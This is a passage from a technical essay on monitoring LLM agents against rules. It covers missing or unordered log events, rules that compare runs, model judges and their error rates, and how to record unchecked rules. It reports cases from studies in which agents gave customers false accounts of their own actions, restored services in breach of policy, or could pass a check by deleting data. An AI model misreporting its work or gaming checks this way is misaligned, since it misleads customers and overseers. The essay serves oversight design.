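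*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) shows how to do this without listing every trace. The monitor keeps the set of states the automaton could be in. For R1, the set is {A} after entry 1. The missing entry could be any of the three events, so the set grows to {A, B, V}, and the *send* in entry 3 reduces it to {A, V}. If entry 2 turns up later and is an approval, the set shrinks to {A}.

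The set also distinguishes two situations that are both "inconclusive" in LTL3. After a fully observed *write, approve, send*, the automaton is in A, so R1 has not been violated and the verdict depends only on future events. When the set is {A, V}, R1 may already have been violated. A log that stores only "inconclusive" for both loses this distinction.

Missing events do not always prevent a verdict. Suppose that the monitor in the example then receives a *write* and a *send* with no gap between them. The *send* leads from A to V, and no event leads out of V, so the set becomes {V} and R1 is violated. The monitor can report this with certainty, although it still cannot judge the first email. Kushwaha and colleagues give a similar case from ordinary programming, where a program that has created an iterator over a collection (c) must not update the collection (u) and then read the next element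 through that iterator (n). If the monitor receives c, then a note that two events are missing, then u and n, there are four possible original sequences, and all are violations because they end in the forbidden pair.

The monitor built by Kushwaha and colleagues reports a violation only when the error state is the only possible state left, so it never raises a false alarm. They prove that no other monitor with this guarantee catches violations that theirs misses. It still misses some real violations. For example, when the original trace was c n n u n n u n and the losses covered both updates, the remaining events also fitted a harmless run. When the monitor reports nothing, either all compatible traces are harmless or some are harmless and others are violations, and only the set of possible states shows which.

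### Absent from the trace, or false

The log in the R1 example showed that an entry was missing, but often there is no sign of a gap. Ferrando and Malvone point out that standard LTL monitoring, like the solver that Li and colleagues use, treats any fact missing from the trace as false. They illustrate the danger with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. In the full trace, the rover finds cuts in the first two barrels and detects gamma radiation at both, then starts back to base for decontamination. The trace that reaches the monitor includes neither the cuts nor the radiation.

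A standard monitor returns two definite verdicts on that trace, and both are wrong. The first property is that at some point the rover finds a barrel without a cut and goes on to the next. The monitor returns "true" because the cut in the first barrel is missing from its trace. The second property, a safety rule, is that the rover does not abort its mission unless there is gamma radiation. The monitor returns "false" because its trace contains a return to base but no radiation. On the full trace, both properties are still inconclusive. Because the errors go in opposite directions, a company could not correct for missing facts by making its monitor stricter or more lenient overall.

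They fix this by recording every fact explicitly as true or false and leaving it out only when it is unknown. They prove that whenever the revised monitor returns "true" or "false", a monitor with the full trace would return the same verdict. The revised monitor also has extra verdicts, including one for a formula that can never be settled from what the monitor can observe. For the office agent, the approval system would have to send "not approved" as its own message, and the monitor would treat a missing message as "unknown".

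A monitor that combines separate verdicts in this way can miss conclusions that the complete set of possible traces would support. Suppose that either Ana or Ben may approve an email, and the log shows that exactly one of them did but not which. Every compatible trace contains an approval, so R1 is satisfied for that email. But a monitor that evaluates one fact at a time returns "unknown" for both "Ana approved" and "Ben approved", and under the definitions in Ferrando and Malvone, "Ana or Ben approved" is then unknown too. Amjad and colleagues describe the same effect for unfinished runs. "Eventually a, or eventually not a" is true before anything has happened, although each half is inconclusive on its own.

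### Unknown order, and what the monitor may assume

Sometimes the monitor has every event but not their order. If the approval system and the mail server keep separate clocks that disagree by a few seconds, the monitor cannot tell which came first when an approval and a sent email are logged close together. R1 holds in one order and fails in the other, so it is undetermined. In *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, Leucker (2025) considers independent actions, which the system could have carried out in either order. He proposes writing rules in a logic whose formulas cannot distinguish such orderings, so that the monitor gives the same verdict for all of them. R1 fits that approach only if approving and sending are not independent. The company could make sending depend on approval by having the email tool wait for a code that the approval system issues for each message.

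Such a code would also help when an event is missing. Bollig gives an example in which the observer cannot see an error, but a visible signal follows every error and appears at no other time, so the signal proves that the error occurred. In a second system, runs with and without the error look identical, so the observer can never tell whether it occurred. If the office's email tool really cannot send without a valid code, a *send* proves an earlier approval even when the approval entry is missing. Of the three traces that fitted the gap in the log, only *write, approve, send* remains, and the monitor can clear the email.

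That verdict depends on a claim about the tool as well as on the recorded events. If a software update lets the tool accept an expired code, the monitor will clear emails that nobody approved, and the events it receives will look the same as before.

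## Constraints that no automatic check can settle

The approval codes would let the monitor clear R1 despite a gap in the log. But the monitor still could not give a verdict on R4, the rule against misleading emails, even if it received every event in the right order. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives a test for such cases. Let q(z) be what a checker observes of a run z, and let f(z) be true if the run satisfies the requirement. Then f can be correctly computed from q for every run exactly when any two runs with the same q also have the same f. If two runs look identical to the checker and only one breaks the requirement, any answer the checker gives will be wrong for one of them.

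The test covers only whether the necessary information is available. Sometimes it is, but nobody knows how to write the program to check the constraint, which is part of the problem with R4. A constraint can lack a usable predicate because the deciding fact never reaches the log, or because the constraint compares several runs, concerns effects that occur after the run, or depends on meaning or intent.

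### Facts that no log contains

Huang examined recorded runs of a phone company's support agent. One rule forbids the agent to restore a suspended line once a record has shown that its contract ended, and a program can check this against the log. But the company presumably wants the agent never to restore a line whose contract has *actually* ended. If a customer's termination letter were unopened in the post room, the log would be the same as it would be without the letter, so no checker that reads only the log can be right in both cases. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls such a policy "undecidable" from the record, which corresponds to the verdict *undetermined*.

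Recording more information narrows the gap between the records and the facts. The tool could query the contract database just before it restores a line, which would catch a termination that staff entered that morning but not a letter they haven't processed. The check on recorded contracts is a *proxy*, a measurable condition that stands in for the one that matters, and the company should state that it misses terminations nobody has entered. Using a language model instead of a simple program to read the same log adds no information about the letter. An employee could find out by opening the post or ringing the customer. Before deployment, the company could measure how long staff take to enter terminations and reduce the delay.

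### Rules that compare runs

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but whose offers must not depend on why the user is busy. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday are both free and the assistant offers Tuesday. That is a perfectly good offer. It still breaks the rule if the assistant would have offered Thursday had Wednesday's confidential interview been an ordinary meeting. For runs t and t′ with the same request, the rule is, in simplified notation:

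∀t, t′ : free(t) = free(t′) ⇒ offer(t) = offer(t′)

A condition on sets of runs is a *hyperproperty*. Any single run satisfies this one, because its offer can only be compared with itself. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor therefore cannot flag anything if it reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A monitor could instead block every offer made after the assistant has read the reasons, but that would also block harmless offers.

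The monitor needs a second run for comparison, so logging the first in more detail doesn't help. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) distinguishes monitors that follow a fixed number of runs side by side from monitors that receive runs one after another. The first kind suits a deliberate replay, in which the system repeats the request with the interview changed to a meeting. In ordinary operation, two sessions will rarely differ only in the reason for a busy slot.

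Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested language models as monitors of a similar rule, that an assistant must not give one customer another customer's data. When the models were told to imagine the second run, their balanced accuracy was 50.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, it was 90.0%. The comparison needs a proxy of its own, because a language model words its answers differently each time. Comparing only the field the customer asked for missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the answer, while comparing everything flagged 75.7% of clean answers.

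A human reviewer who sees only one run can judge compliance no better than the monitor can. The most practical approach is probably to run paired tests before deployment, using calendars that differ only in the reason for a busy slot. Pandey and colleagues point out that even repeated comparisons give only statistical evidence if the agent's behaviour varies at random.

### Effects after the run

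Suppose the company adds a rule that no email may cause a customer to miss a payment deadline. If the agent's run ends on Monday and the deadline is on Friday, the trace stops too early to show whether the email broke the rule. The answer will exist by Friday, unlike for the complaints rule, which no finite trace can settle.

The company could record more by linking each email to the payment system and checking on Saturday whether the customer paid. By then it is too late to stop the email, and a missed payment doesn't show that the email caused it. As a proxy, the company could check before sending that the date in the email matches the billing record. This check misses an email that gives the right date confusingly or goes to an address the customer no longer reads. A model judge can only predict how a reader will react, because the reaction hasn't happened yet. For large bills, an employee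 could phone the customer on Thursday.

The company could also try out the wording on a few readers before deployment. Such tests need evidence too, which limits the rules they can cover. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow written procedures, such as deleting clinical notes after processing them. In one test, the agent did the visible work but left the notes on disk. Chen and colleagues reduced 4,500 procedure files to 86 test cases, partly because they kept only rules they could test locally and grade from lasting evidence. This excluded procedures that depended on outside services, although effects outside the test environment are often the ones a company most needs to know about. They labelled a run inconclusive when it left too little evidence.

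### What a proxy for R4 measures

R4 has practical consequences. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot.

The office could use the proxy "every date and amount in the email matches the customer's record". A program can extract the figures and compare them, but this tests whether the email contradicts the record, so an email that gives the correct price and omits the cancellation fee passes. Huang uses true facts selected to mislead as an example of a failure that none of the methods in his study can decide. The proxy also raises false alarms, for instance when an email repeats a customer's mistaken figure to correct it.

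Another proxy compares what the agent tells the customer with what it did. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of agents under banking conduct rules, used two language models to judge the agents' messages. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes with a rule violation, both judges found that the message denied the action the agent had carried out. Typically, the agent processed a customer's withdrawal from a credit agreement after the deadline, then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired. The customer's scripted follow-up question assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the denial. A check for such contradictions would catch a serious kind of misleading message, because the trace records the withdrawal, but it would miss false statements about anything outside the trace.

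The same study shows that someone has to decide what "misleading" covers. When a transfer produces a screening match, the bank's manual requires the agent to tell the customer that the transfer "is under standard processing". The judges often labelled this misleading, and the study excluded those labels. A better model would not have resolved the problem, because two of the bank's own rules conflict.

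R4 can also become partly checkable before deployment. If the agent may send only lawyer-approved templates, with fields filled from the customer's record, a program can check that each email complies. The check shows whether the email has an approved form, but a template that is accurate for most customers can still mislead one with an unusual contract.

### What a model judge measures

If the company asks a language model whether an email is misleading, it learns how that model answers given that prompt and those documents, which doesn't establish whether the email is misleading. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) makes the same distinction for the condition "contains PII" (personally identifying information), which only a fallible judge can evaluate. Similarly, a command alone doesn't show whether the user wanted its effects. The AI company Anthropic describes an agent that misinterpreted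 an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. The same command would have been fine if the user had wanted those branches deleted.

Some published error rates for model judges are encouraging. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model judge caught 88.9% of the answers that most human annotators considered deceptive, and 94.4% of its flags were right, with unclear cases excluded. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) used three yes-or-no questions, including one about truthfulness to the conversation, on 522 support cases. The model judge beat human annotators on almost every metric when both were compared with an expert auditor's labels.

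Other judges are much less accurate. *PROBE* (2026) reports on a judge that checked compliance with four policies that required interpreting meaning. On 207 instances, people found violations in 20% and the judge in 77%, with 121 false alarms and 4 misses. The two human annotators disagreed on only one instance, so the policies were clear enough for people to apply consistently. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), one judge raised 2 false alarms on 186 cases from the Enron dataset and 58 on 252 cases from the Registrar dataset. A company therefore can't rely on a judge's error rates from someone else's data. It has to have people label some of its own emails and compare their labels with the judge's.

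High agreement can also hide a judge's errors. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), human reviewers and a committee of three models agreed on 24 of 30 runs, but the committee found only one of the five violations that the humans found. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.14. The two judges in the banking study agreed on 98.4% of episodes (κ = 0.84), but two models can make the same mistake.

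The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose 10 of the office's next 1,000 emails are misleading, and the judge has the error rates reported in *Confidently Deceptive*, including false alarms on 11.4% of honest answers. It would catch about 9 of the 10 misleading emails and wrongly flag about 113 of the other 990. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct, compared with 94% in the study, where the published rates imply that about two-thirds of the answers were deceptive. The judge would still be useful, because a person could find nearly all the misleading emails by reading the 122 it flagged, and only about one in 900 of the rest would be misleading.

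Judges tend to do better on narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement between the judge and people on checks such as which files an agent had read, but poor agreement when the judge had to follow every action through a long log. *Think Before You Act* (2026) breaks a policy into yes-or-no questions and combines the answers with a Boolean rule. Its compiler drops any question on which the judge confidently reports a violation in more than 10% of a tool's development calls. This reduces false alarms, but no model then checks that part of the policy.

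A judge that reads an email can also follow instructions hidden in it. The policy engine in *Sapien* limits the damage by giving the judge just the texts it needs and by letting its answer only narrow what the fixed rules permit. If an attacker tricks the judge into answering "yes", the fixed rules still block an email to a forbidden address.

The usual alternative is human review, but people make mistakes too, especially when they have many routine decisions to make. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that in internal evaluations its classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through permission prompts. Anthropic sells the product and gives no figures for this comparison. For R4, a careful reader with time to look up the customer's contract would probably judge better than either the classifier or those developers.

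### Labels from a model, order from a formula

Many constraints combine meaning with order. One example from Alamdari and colleagues requires an agent to greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before going on. No simple program recognises a warm greeting, but once each message has labels, a program can check the order. In their system, TRAC, a language model reads each step and decides which propositions are true. A program then applies *progression*, which rewrites a temporal formula into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy:

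F (pickup ∧ X F putdown) becomes F putdown once *pickup* is true.

(X means "at the next step".) If the formula reduces to false, the run has broken the rule, and TRAC can list the steps that led to the violation.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this on agents' action logs from a package-delivery problem, a text-based cooking game and a simulated science laboratory, with 40 runs. They compared TRAC with language models that read the log and the rules and identified violations themselves. TRAC with a small labelling model matched or beat the largest models working alone. Giving those models the correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they struggled with the order of events. On artificial traces, smaller models began to fail when two relevant events were about ten steps apart, and stronger ones did worse when the formula was complex. The models date from 2025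 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The comparison also favours TRAC somewhat, because the reference verdicts came from TRAC's own monitor with perfect labels.

The models labelled 98–99% of propositions correctly in the laboratory, 87–99% in the cooking game and 77–79% in the delivery problem. The proof that TRAC's verdicts are sound assumes that every label is correct. If a verdict depended on 50 independent labels, each right 98% of the time, all 50 would be right in about 36% of runs. Partly for this reason, one version of TRAC resets the formula after each verdict and keeps monitoring.

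The method adds little for R4. The formula, G (send → ¬misleading), has almost no temporal structure, so the result depends on whether "misleading" is labelled correctly. Most of the labels in the tests were much easier to assign, such as whether the agent took a knife.

### Matching each requirement to its evidence

Huang applies the information test to whole methods. An assessor has the complete log after the run, and the agent has its own context when it decides. A gate has that context and the proposed call, and it can only refuse the call. An assessor can therefore use the log to check the rule "Run a diagnostic after every repair", but a gate cannot enforce it, because refusing calls does not make the agent run a diagnostic.

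A ledger then records the status of every requirement. A requirement is *established* if the evidence meets a standard fixed in advance, *addressed but not established* if some method can examine it but the evidence does not meet that standard, and *unaddressed* if no method in use can examine it.

Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs of a telecom support agent, using 20 rules extracted from the company's policy and workflow. The benchmark's scoring, which is based only on the outcome, failed 231 runs. Adding the rule checker raised the number of flagged runs to 391. The added runs include 22 that the benchmark had scored as successes, in which the agent restored a line after reading that its contract had ended.

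Checking whether the agent's own readings supported its claims and data top-ups brought the total to 401. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold a top-up anyway. In 112 runs, it declared a fault fixed without a healthy diagnostic result after its last change. Such a claim may still be true, so this check is another partial proxy for R4. A predictor trained on the benchmark's scores raised the total to 407.

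| Requirement | Evidence that can decide it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Check data usage before a top-up | Complete log | Established for these runs: 181 applicable, no violations |
| No restoration after a record shows an ended contract | Complete log | Addressed, not established: 30 violations in 32 applicable runs |
| The same rule, with a gate in front of the tool | Agent's context and proposed call | Established if every restoration passes through the gate |
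| Actions rest on facts that still stand | Agent's context at the decision | Addressed, not established: 117 runs fail |
| No restoration if the contract has actually ended | True state of the contract | Unaddressed |

Huang uses the term *residual* for the 49 runs that no method flagged, the requirements that are unmet or unaddressed, and the requirements that nobody has written down. He does not count the 49 runs as compliant, because they could contain failures that none of the methods targets. The numbers depend on one reading of the policy and on simplified versions of the methods. Under Huang's definitions, R4 could become established only if the company first accepted a judge's answers as evidence about R4 and then measured the judge's errors on the company's own emails.

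### Keeping an unchecked rule on the list

The company keeps its rules in a file that the monitor reads, and must decide whether to include R4. If R4 is missing, no report generated from the file will mention it, and no one may be responsible for it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends marking which rules a program can check and which need judgment, so that each goes to the right mechanism. *CrossAudit* (2026), a design for auditing AI-assisted research, requires an auditor to escalate matters beyond the available evidence instead of guessing. If the file had an entry for R4 with a named owner, the monitor could send such cases to that owner. *NOMOS* (2026) stores the exact policy sentence with each compiled rule, which would also let a reader find the sentences that have no rule.

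The argument against such a list is that people may mistake it for protection. A manager who reads "40 rules monitored, no violations" may not realise that a program checks only six of them. Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems. People can also find it convenient to label a rule "unchecked" when it should be checked. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses "Pretty Please" for rules that a company only puts in a prompt even though a firm enforcement mechanism exists. R2, the daily limit, could end up in the "unchecked" category with R4.

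This objection is mainly about how the company counts its rules. The company can keep R4 on the list without counting it as checked. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow the rules of software projects, has checks for 823 mandatory rules and deliberately has none for 166 that say only "should". If nothing in a run triggers a rule, the result is "inapplicable" and doesn't count as a pass.

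Some rules should stay inactive until someone rewrites them. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from users' corrections, gives each rule a programmed check or a model-based check, or treats it as guidance without a check. If a rule's meaning remains ambiguous, the system keeps it inactive. R4 would have to stay inactive if the company couldn't say whether wording required by its own manual can count as misleading, because a human reviewer couldn't apply the rule either.

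Once that is clear, the entry for R4 could name the head of customer service as its owner, list the date-and-amount proxy with a note that it misses omissions, and give the judge's error rates on the company's own emails. It could also state that someone reads one email in twenty, though the monitor still has to record something about R4 for the other nineteen.

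## What to report and what to do when the evidence is missing

The monitor can record R4 as not violated, violated or undetermined for the nineteen emails that nobody reads. The same options apply to R3, the rule against unredacted data from restricted records, whenever an email's origin labels do not arrive. Under the *non-violation default*, the monitor records constraints it cannot assess as not violated.

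With any of the three entries, the company can allow the email, block it for good, or hold it until the labels arrive or a person has looked at it. Engineers say a system *fails open* if it allows an action whose check could not finish, and *fails closed* if it blocks the action. The table shows the combinations of entry and response for an email without labels.

| R3 recorded as | Allow | Hold | Block |
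|---|---|---|---|
| Not violated | The email goes out and looks like a cleared one in the log | It waits, and the log doesn't explain why | It never goes, although the log shows no fault |
| Violated | It goes out, and the log shows a breach that may not have happened | It waits under suspicion | It never goes, and later counts include it as a breach prevented |
| Undetermined | It goes out, and the log shows that no check was possible | It waits for labels or a reader | It never goes, and the log gives missing evidence as the reason |

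A company can end up with "not violated" and "allow" without choosing either. If the monitor writes an entry only when it finds a breach, and the email tool stops only on such an entry, every check that can't be completed falls in the top left cell.

The entry also changes the figures the company reports. Suppose that on another day the monitor checks R3 on 32 emails, finds two breaches, and cannot check six more. Counting the six as compliant gives a compliance rate of 36 out of 38, or 95%. Counting them as breaches gives 30 out of 38, or 79%. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, 2026) point out that neither distortion produces a warning. They require a third state, "unevaluated", and their software leaves such actions out of the calculation, which here gives 30 out of 32, or 94%. That figure is fair only if the six emails resemble the other 32, so the company should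 report the number of unchecked emails next to it.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

The non-violation default is conservative only in an auditor's sense, in that it keeps the monitor from reporting a breach without proof. To a safety engineer, being conservative means letting nothing run without evidence that it is safe. The default doesn't require that evidence, so it does nothing to stop an email full of restricted data.

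Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among its design principles, meaning that a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. One of their arguments is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let the wrong ones in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, if the company holds an email because its labels are missing, the person waiting for it will ask where it is, but nobody has a reason to ask about an email that went out unchecked.

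The two kinds of caution are compatible. An airline clerk who can't read a damaged passport can refuse boarding without accusing the passenger of forgery. Similarly, the company can hold an email and record R3 as undetermined. "Undetermined" is also more careful than "not violated", which a reader may take to mean that the monitor checked the email and found it clean.

### The case for the default

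The non-violation default protects people and systems from false accusations. The approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged harmless runs because the traces could not contain approvals. A company that withdrew agents or questioned staff because of such flags would be blaming them for gaps in its own logging.

It also lets work continue when a rule can never be checked. A company that recorded R4 as violated, and blocked every email with a violation, would send no email at all. Also, if the monitor raised an alarm for every unread email, staff would soon ignore its alarms, including the ones about real breaches.

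Both arguments are good reasons not to record "violated", but neither favours "not violated" over "undetermined". Recording "undetermined" also accuses nobody, and whether the work stops depends on the response to it. The only remaining reason to record "not violated" is convenience, since many existing logs and dashboards have room for only two values. A second field solves that problem, as in the software that Bhardwaj and colleagues built, which stores whether an evaluation took place separately from its result.

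The default also rewards poor logging. Suppose one team labels all its data and the monitor finds two breaches in 200 emails, while another team labels nothing and the monitor finds none. Under the non-violation default, the second team has the better record. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a control layer for company agents, designed so that leaving out evidence cannot help an action get approved. If a required document is missing, expired or unsigned, an action that would otherwise go ahead goes to a human reviewer instead. The paper states this guarantee only for requests that match no prohibition, so it doesn't cover cases where the missing fact would have triggered a prohibition.

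Recording "violated" reverses the incentive, because a team has to produce evidence to pass. This can be sensible in a test, where a false failure usually requires little more than another run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, counts an indeterminate result as a failure for safety rules. For quality rules, such as whether an answer was well reasoned, it leaves the result out of the calculation and reports it separately.

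The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It grades an agent's finished work against a list of criteria and marks a criterion "met" only if verified evidence supports it. It marks all others "unmet", including any still unresolved when the investigation's budget runs out. These grades can serve as rewards in training, where accepting unsupported claims of success would teach the agent to make more of them.

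But "unmet" then covers two different findings. In one example, the agent recorded a total of $1,147 for purchases that came to $1,832.48 in the account data, so the evidence contradicts the report. In another, the grader could not retrieve the source for a claim that the agent had emailed the report. That claim may be false, but the failed retrieval doesn't show that it is. Sanayei and colleagues attach to each verdict a receipt listing the evidence used, which readers need to tell a contradicted criterion from an unproved one. A company that copied only the "unmet" grades into a disciplinary file would be making accusations that the grader had not established.

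### How databases and access-control systems treat an unknown

SQL, the standard language for databases, has two features that treat unknown results differently. A database can store a missing value as NULL, and comparing NULL with a number gives *unknown* rather than true or false. Suppose the company keeps one row for each email, with a column for the number of unredacted restricted items, and adds a CHECK constraint requiring that number to be zero. A CHECK constraint rejects a row only if the condition is false, so the database rejects the two breaches but accepts the six emails with NULL in that column.

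A query's WHERE clause keeps a row only if its condition is true. If the company asks for the emails where the number is zero, it gets 30 rows, and if it asks for those where the number is not zero, it gets none. The six emails with no number appear in neither list, even though they passed the constraint.

SQL's lenient rule suits optional data, since a CHECK that a discount lies between 0 and 100 should not force every customer to have a discount. If the value is required, the designer can add a NOT NULL constraint to reject rows without it. With only the CHECK, SQL treats a missing value as a non-violation and allows the row.

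XACML 3.0, an access-control standard that the industry body OASIS published in 2013, puts the verdict and the response in separate components. A *decision point* evaluates a request and returns Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. Indeterminate means it could not evaluate the request, for instance because an attribute was missing or a server did not respond. NotApplicable means it found no policy for the request. Under R1, an email to a colleague would be NotApplicable, and an outside email would be Indeterminate if the approval log was offline.

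An *enforcement point* then grants or refuses access. The standard describes a deny-biased version, which grants access only on Permit, and a permit-biased version, which refuses it only on Deny. If the decision is Indeterminate, the deny-biased version therefore refuses access and the permit-biased version grants it. The decision is still Indeterminate in both cases, so an auditor who has stored it can find the requests that could not be evaluated.

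Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon, fails closed on errors in policies that permit requests and open on errors in policies that forbid them. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a single matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". But if a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar skips it, so it can allow a request that a skipped "forbid" would have blocked.

Suppose one policy permits the office agent to send email, and another forbids it when the email's `restricted` attribute is true. If the attribute is missing, reading it causes an error, Cedar skips the "forbid" policy, and the email is sent. Cedar's designers chose to skip policies that cause errors because, if any error led to a refusal, one badly written policy could shut down a whole application. Cedar has a validator that finds most such mistakes before the policies are used. Cedar also returns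 any errors with each decision, so the calling program can refuse the request itself. Alternatively, the company can apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle in this one rule by forbidding sending *unless* the attribute is present and false, so that an email without the attribute isn't sent.

### An empty answer and no answer

Before the monitor records anything as undetermined, it has to establish what is missing. A search that finds nothing can be informative. Song requires each piece of evidence to carry one of four statuses: *resolved* with a value, *empty match* if the search worked and found nothing, *lookup error* if the search failed, or *stale*. Without these statuses, for example, an agent might treat a facility as having zero capacity because its database timed out, or report "no outage" because it could not reach the monitoring system.

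For R1, the monitor searches the approval log for the current draft.

| Result of the search | What happened | Verdict on R1 if the email goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The log returned an approval | Cleared |
| Empty match | The log answered and contains no approval | Violated, if every approval reaches this log |
| Lookup error | The log did not answer | Undetermined |
| Stale | The monitor had only yesterday's copy | Undetermined, unless that copy contains the approval |

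The condition on the empty match matters most because, if managers sometimes approve emails by phone, finding nothing in the log doesn't show that nobody approved. Song has each contract specify when an empty match counts as a verified negative, depending on how completely the source covers the facts. XACML policy writers must make a related choice for each attribute lookup, using a setting called MustBePresent that determines whether a missing attribute gives Indeterminate or an empty collection.

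Software can easily confuse missing evidence with a false result. In an earlier version of the library behind *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, one component stored facts in nested form and another in flat form. A constraint on whether the output contained personal data worked during enforcement but silently evaluated to false during measurement, so the same contract had two different compliance rates.

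Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Bounded Loops* that when an agent produces nothing to check, that is a finding about the work. In their design, an agent retries a task until an independent check passes. The check can return PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY. It may return INCAPACITY only if someone invoked it wrongly, or if a file that the agent was never allowed to write is missing or unreadable. If the agent was supposed to write a data file and left it empty or unreadable, the check must return PASS or REJECT. If the check's own reference data is unreadable, the run stops, because the agent could not repair it by trying again. The two failures can look identical when they occur, so the classification depends on a list of protected files that the author wrote before the run.

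Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their own checkers returned "not judged" when the agent's file was empty or malformed. When they tested the checkers on 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work, 84 were excluded from the results as "not judged", and the error rate on the rest appeared to be zero. The main danger of leaving unevaluated cases out of a calculation is that they may be the hard ones.

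A check can return an answer about the work and still be wrong. One of their checks required a set of accounts to balance and every transaction to have a category. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the books. The fix was to check first that the original transactions were still there. R3 needs a similar precaution, because a draft could have no labels either because it contains no record data or because the label service failed. The agent's software should therefore send an explicit message when a draft draws on no records, so that the monitor can distinguish the two cases.

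The company can also require the evidence itself. A fifth rule could require every draft to arrive with labels or with that message. A draft with neither would violate the fifth rule, while R3 would remain undetermined. The second team from the earlier comparison would then have 200 recorded violations instead of none, all for missing evidence and not for leaking data.

### What abstaining costs

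*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for answers about company finances. It rejects an answer if a required check proves a violation, accepts it if every required check passes, and otherwise abstains. For example, an analyst working as of a certain date must not use later documents. If a cited document appeared after that date, the check fails, but if the verifier can't establish when the document appeared, it abstains.

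In a test, FinVerify checked 357 answers by financial agents, of which 190 were wrong. It accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while a language model acting as judge accepted 120. FinVerify abstained on 67 answers, and the published counts imply that 34 of these were wrong and 33 right. Recording all 67 as violated, or all 67 as not violated, would have made about half the entries false, so "undetermined" was the only entry that the evidence supported on this test.

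The word "proved" overstates how reliable the rejections were, since 65 of the 200 rejected answers were correct according to the dataset. The comparison is also limited because FinVerify could read financial tables that the judge could not, and because Guan and colleagues derived its checks from the wrong answers in the same dataset.

How often FinVerify abstained varied with the available evidence. It abstained on fewer than 1% of 600 answers where official filings contained the figures and the relationships between them. It abstained on about a quarter of a set of 67 questions whose answers often depended on definitions or interpretation. A company that wants fewer undetermined verdicts will probably gain more from better records than from a verifier that decides on weaker evidence.

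An agent or verifier that always abstains never makes a false claim, but it is useless. Song therefore separates appropriate abstentions, where evidence was missing or out of date, from avoidable ones, where the agent had both the evidence and the authority to act. Limiting the rate of avoidable abstentions keeps an agent from passing its safety tests by sending everything to a person. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* illustrates this with constructed examples and doesn't measure how well the limits work in a deployed system.

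Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their control layer, which sends an action to human review if no policy covers it or evidence is missing. On 60,000 synthetic cases, it never allowed an action that should have been stopped according to the reference answers. On 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, it and other rule-based engines were more cautious than two human annotators, who agreed with each other on every case. A general-purpose language model came closer to the annotators' decisions. The rule-based engines might still be better for irreversible actions, but each unnecessary review takes up somebody's time.

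### Combining the verdicts

An email is subject to several constraints, and someone will want a single verdict on it. The usual rule is that any violation wins, and that otherwise any unknown prevents clearance. If v₁, …, vₙ are the verdicts on the n required constraints, the overall verdict is

- *violated* if at least one vᵢ is violated,
- *undetermined* if none is violated but at least one is undetermined,
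- *cleared* if n ≥ 1 and every vᵢ is cleared.

This rule is the three-valued "and" in Kleene's logic. Passing R1 and R2 can't make up for missing evidence on R3. If the checks were averaged into a score instead, nine passes could outweigh one breach.

Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents*, distinguish two kinds of unknown. If any fact violates the rule, the result is "does not meet". Otherwise, a missing fact gives "missing information", and an uncertain one gives "uncertain". If none of these applies, the result is "meets". Their program also adds an entry marked "missing" for any required fact that the extraction step did not return. Without these entries, a document could pass even though a required fact was never extracted.

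False passes were still common in their tests. The combining rule always gives the same output for the same facts, but the language models that read those facts from large drawings often got them wrong.

The condition n ≥ 1 deals with an empty list, for which "every verdict is cleared" would be trivially true. FinVerify abstains in that case. A list that omits only some of the required checks is harder to detect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, describe an agent that redesigns a cooling plate for a battery and must meet limits on temperature and pressure drop. If its plan leaves out pressure drop, the record contains no violation and no unknown. They therefore require a further condition, specific to the kind of decision, before a positive result. Tests of their prototypes still found mandatory checks that the software had omitted.

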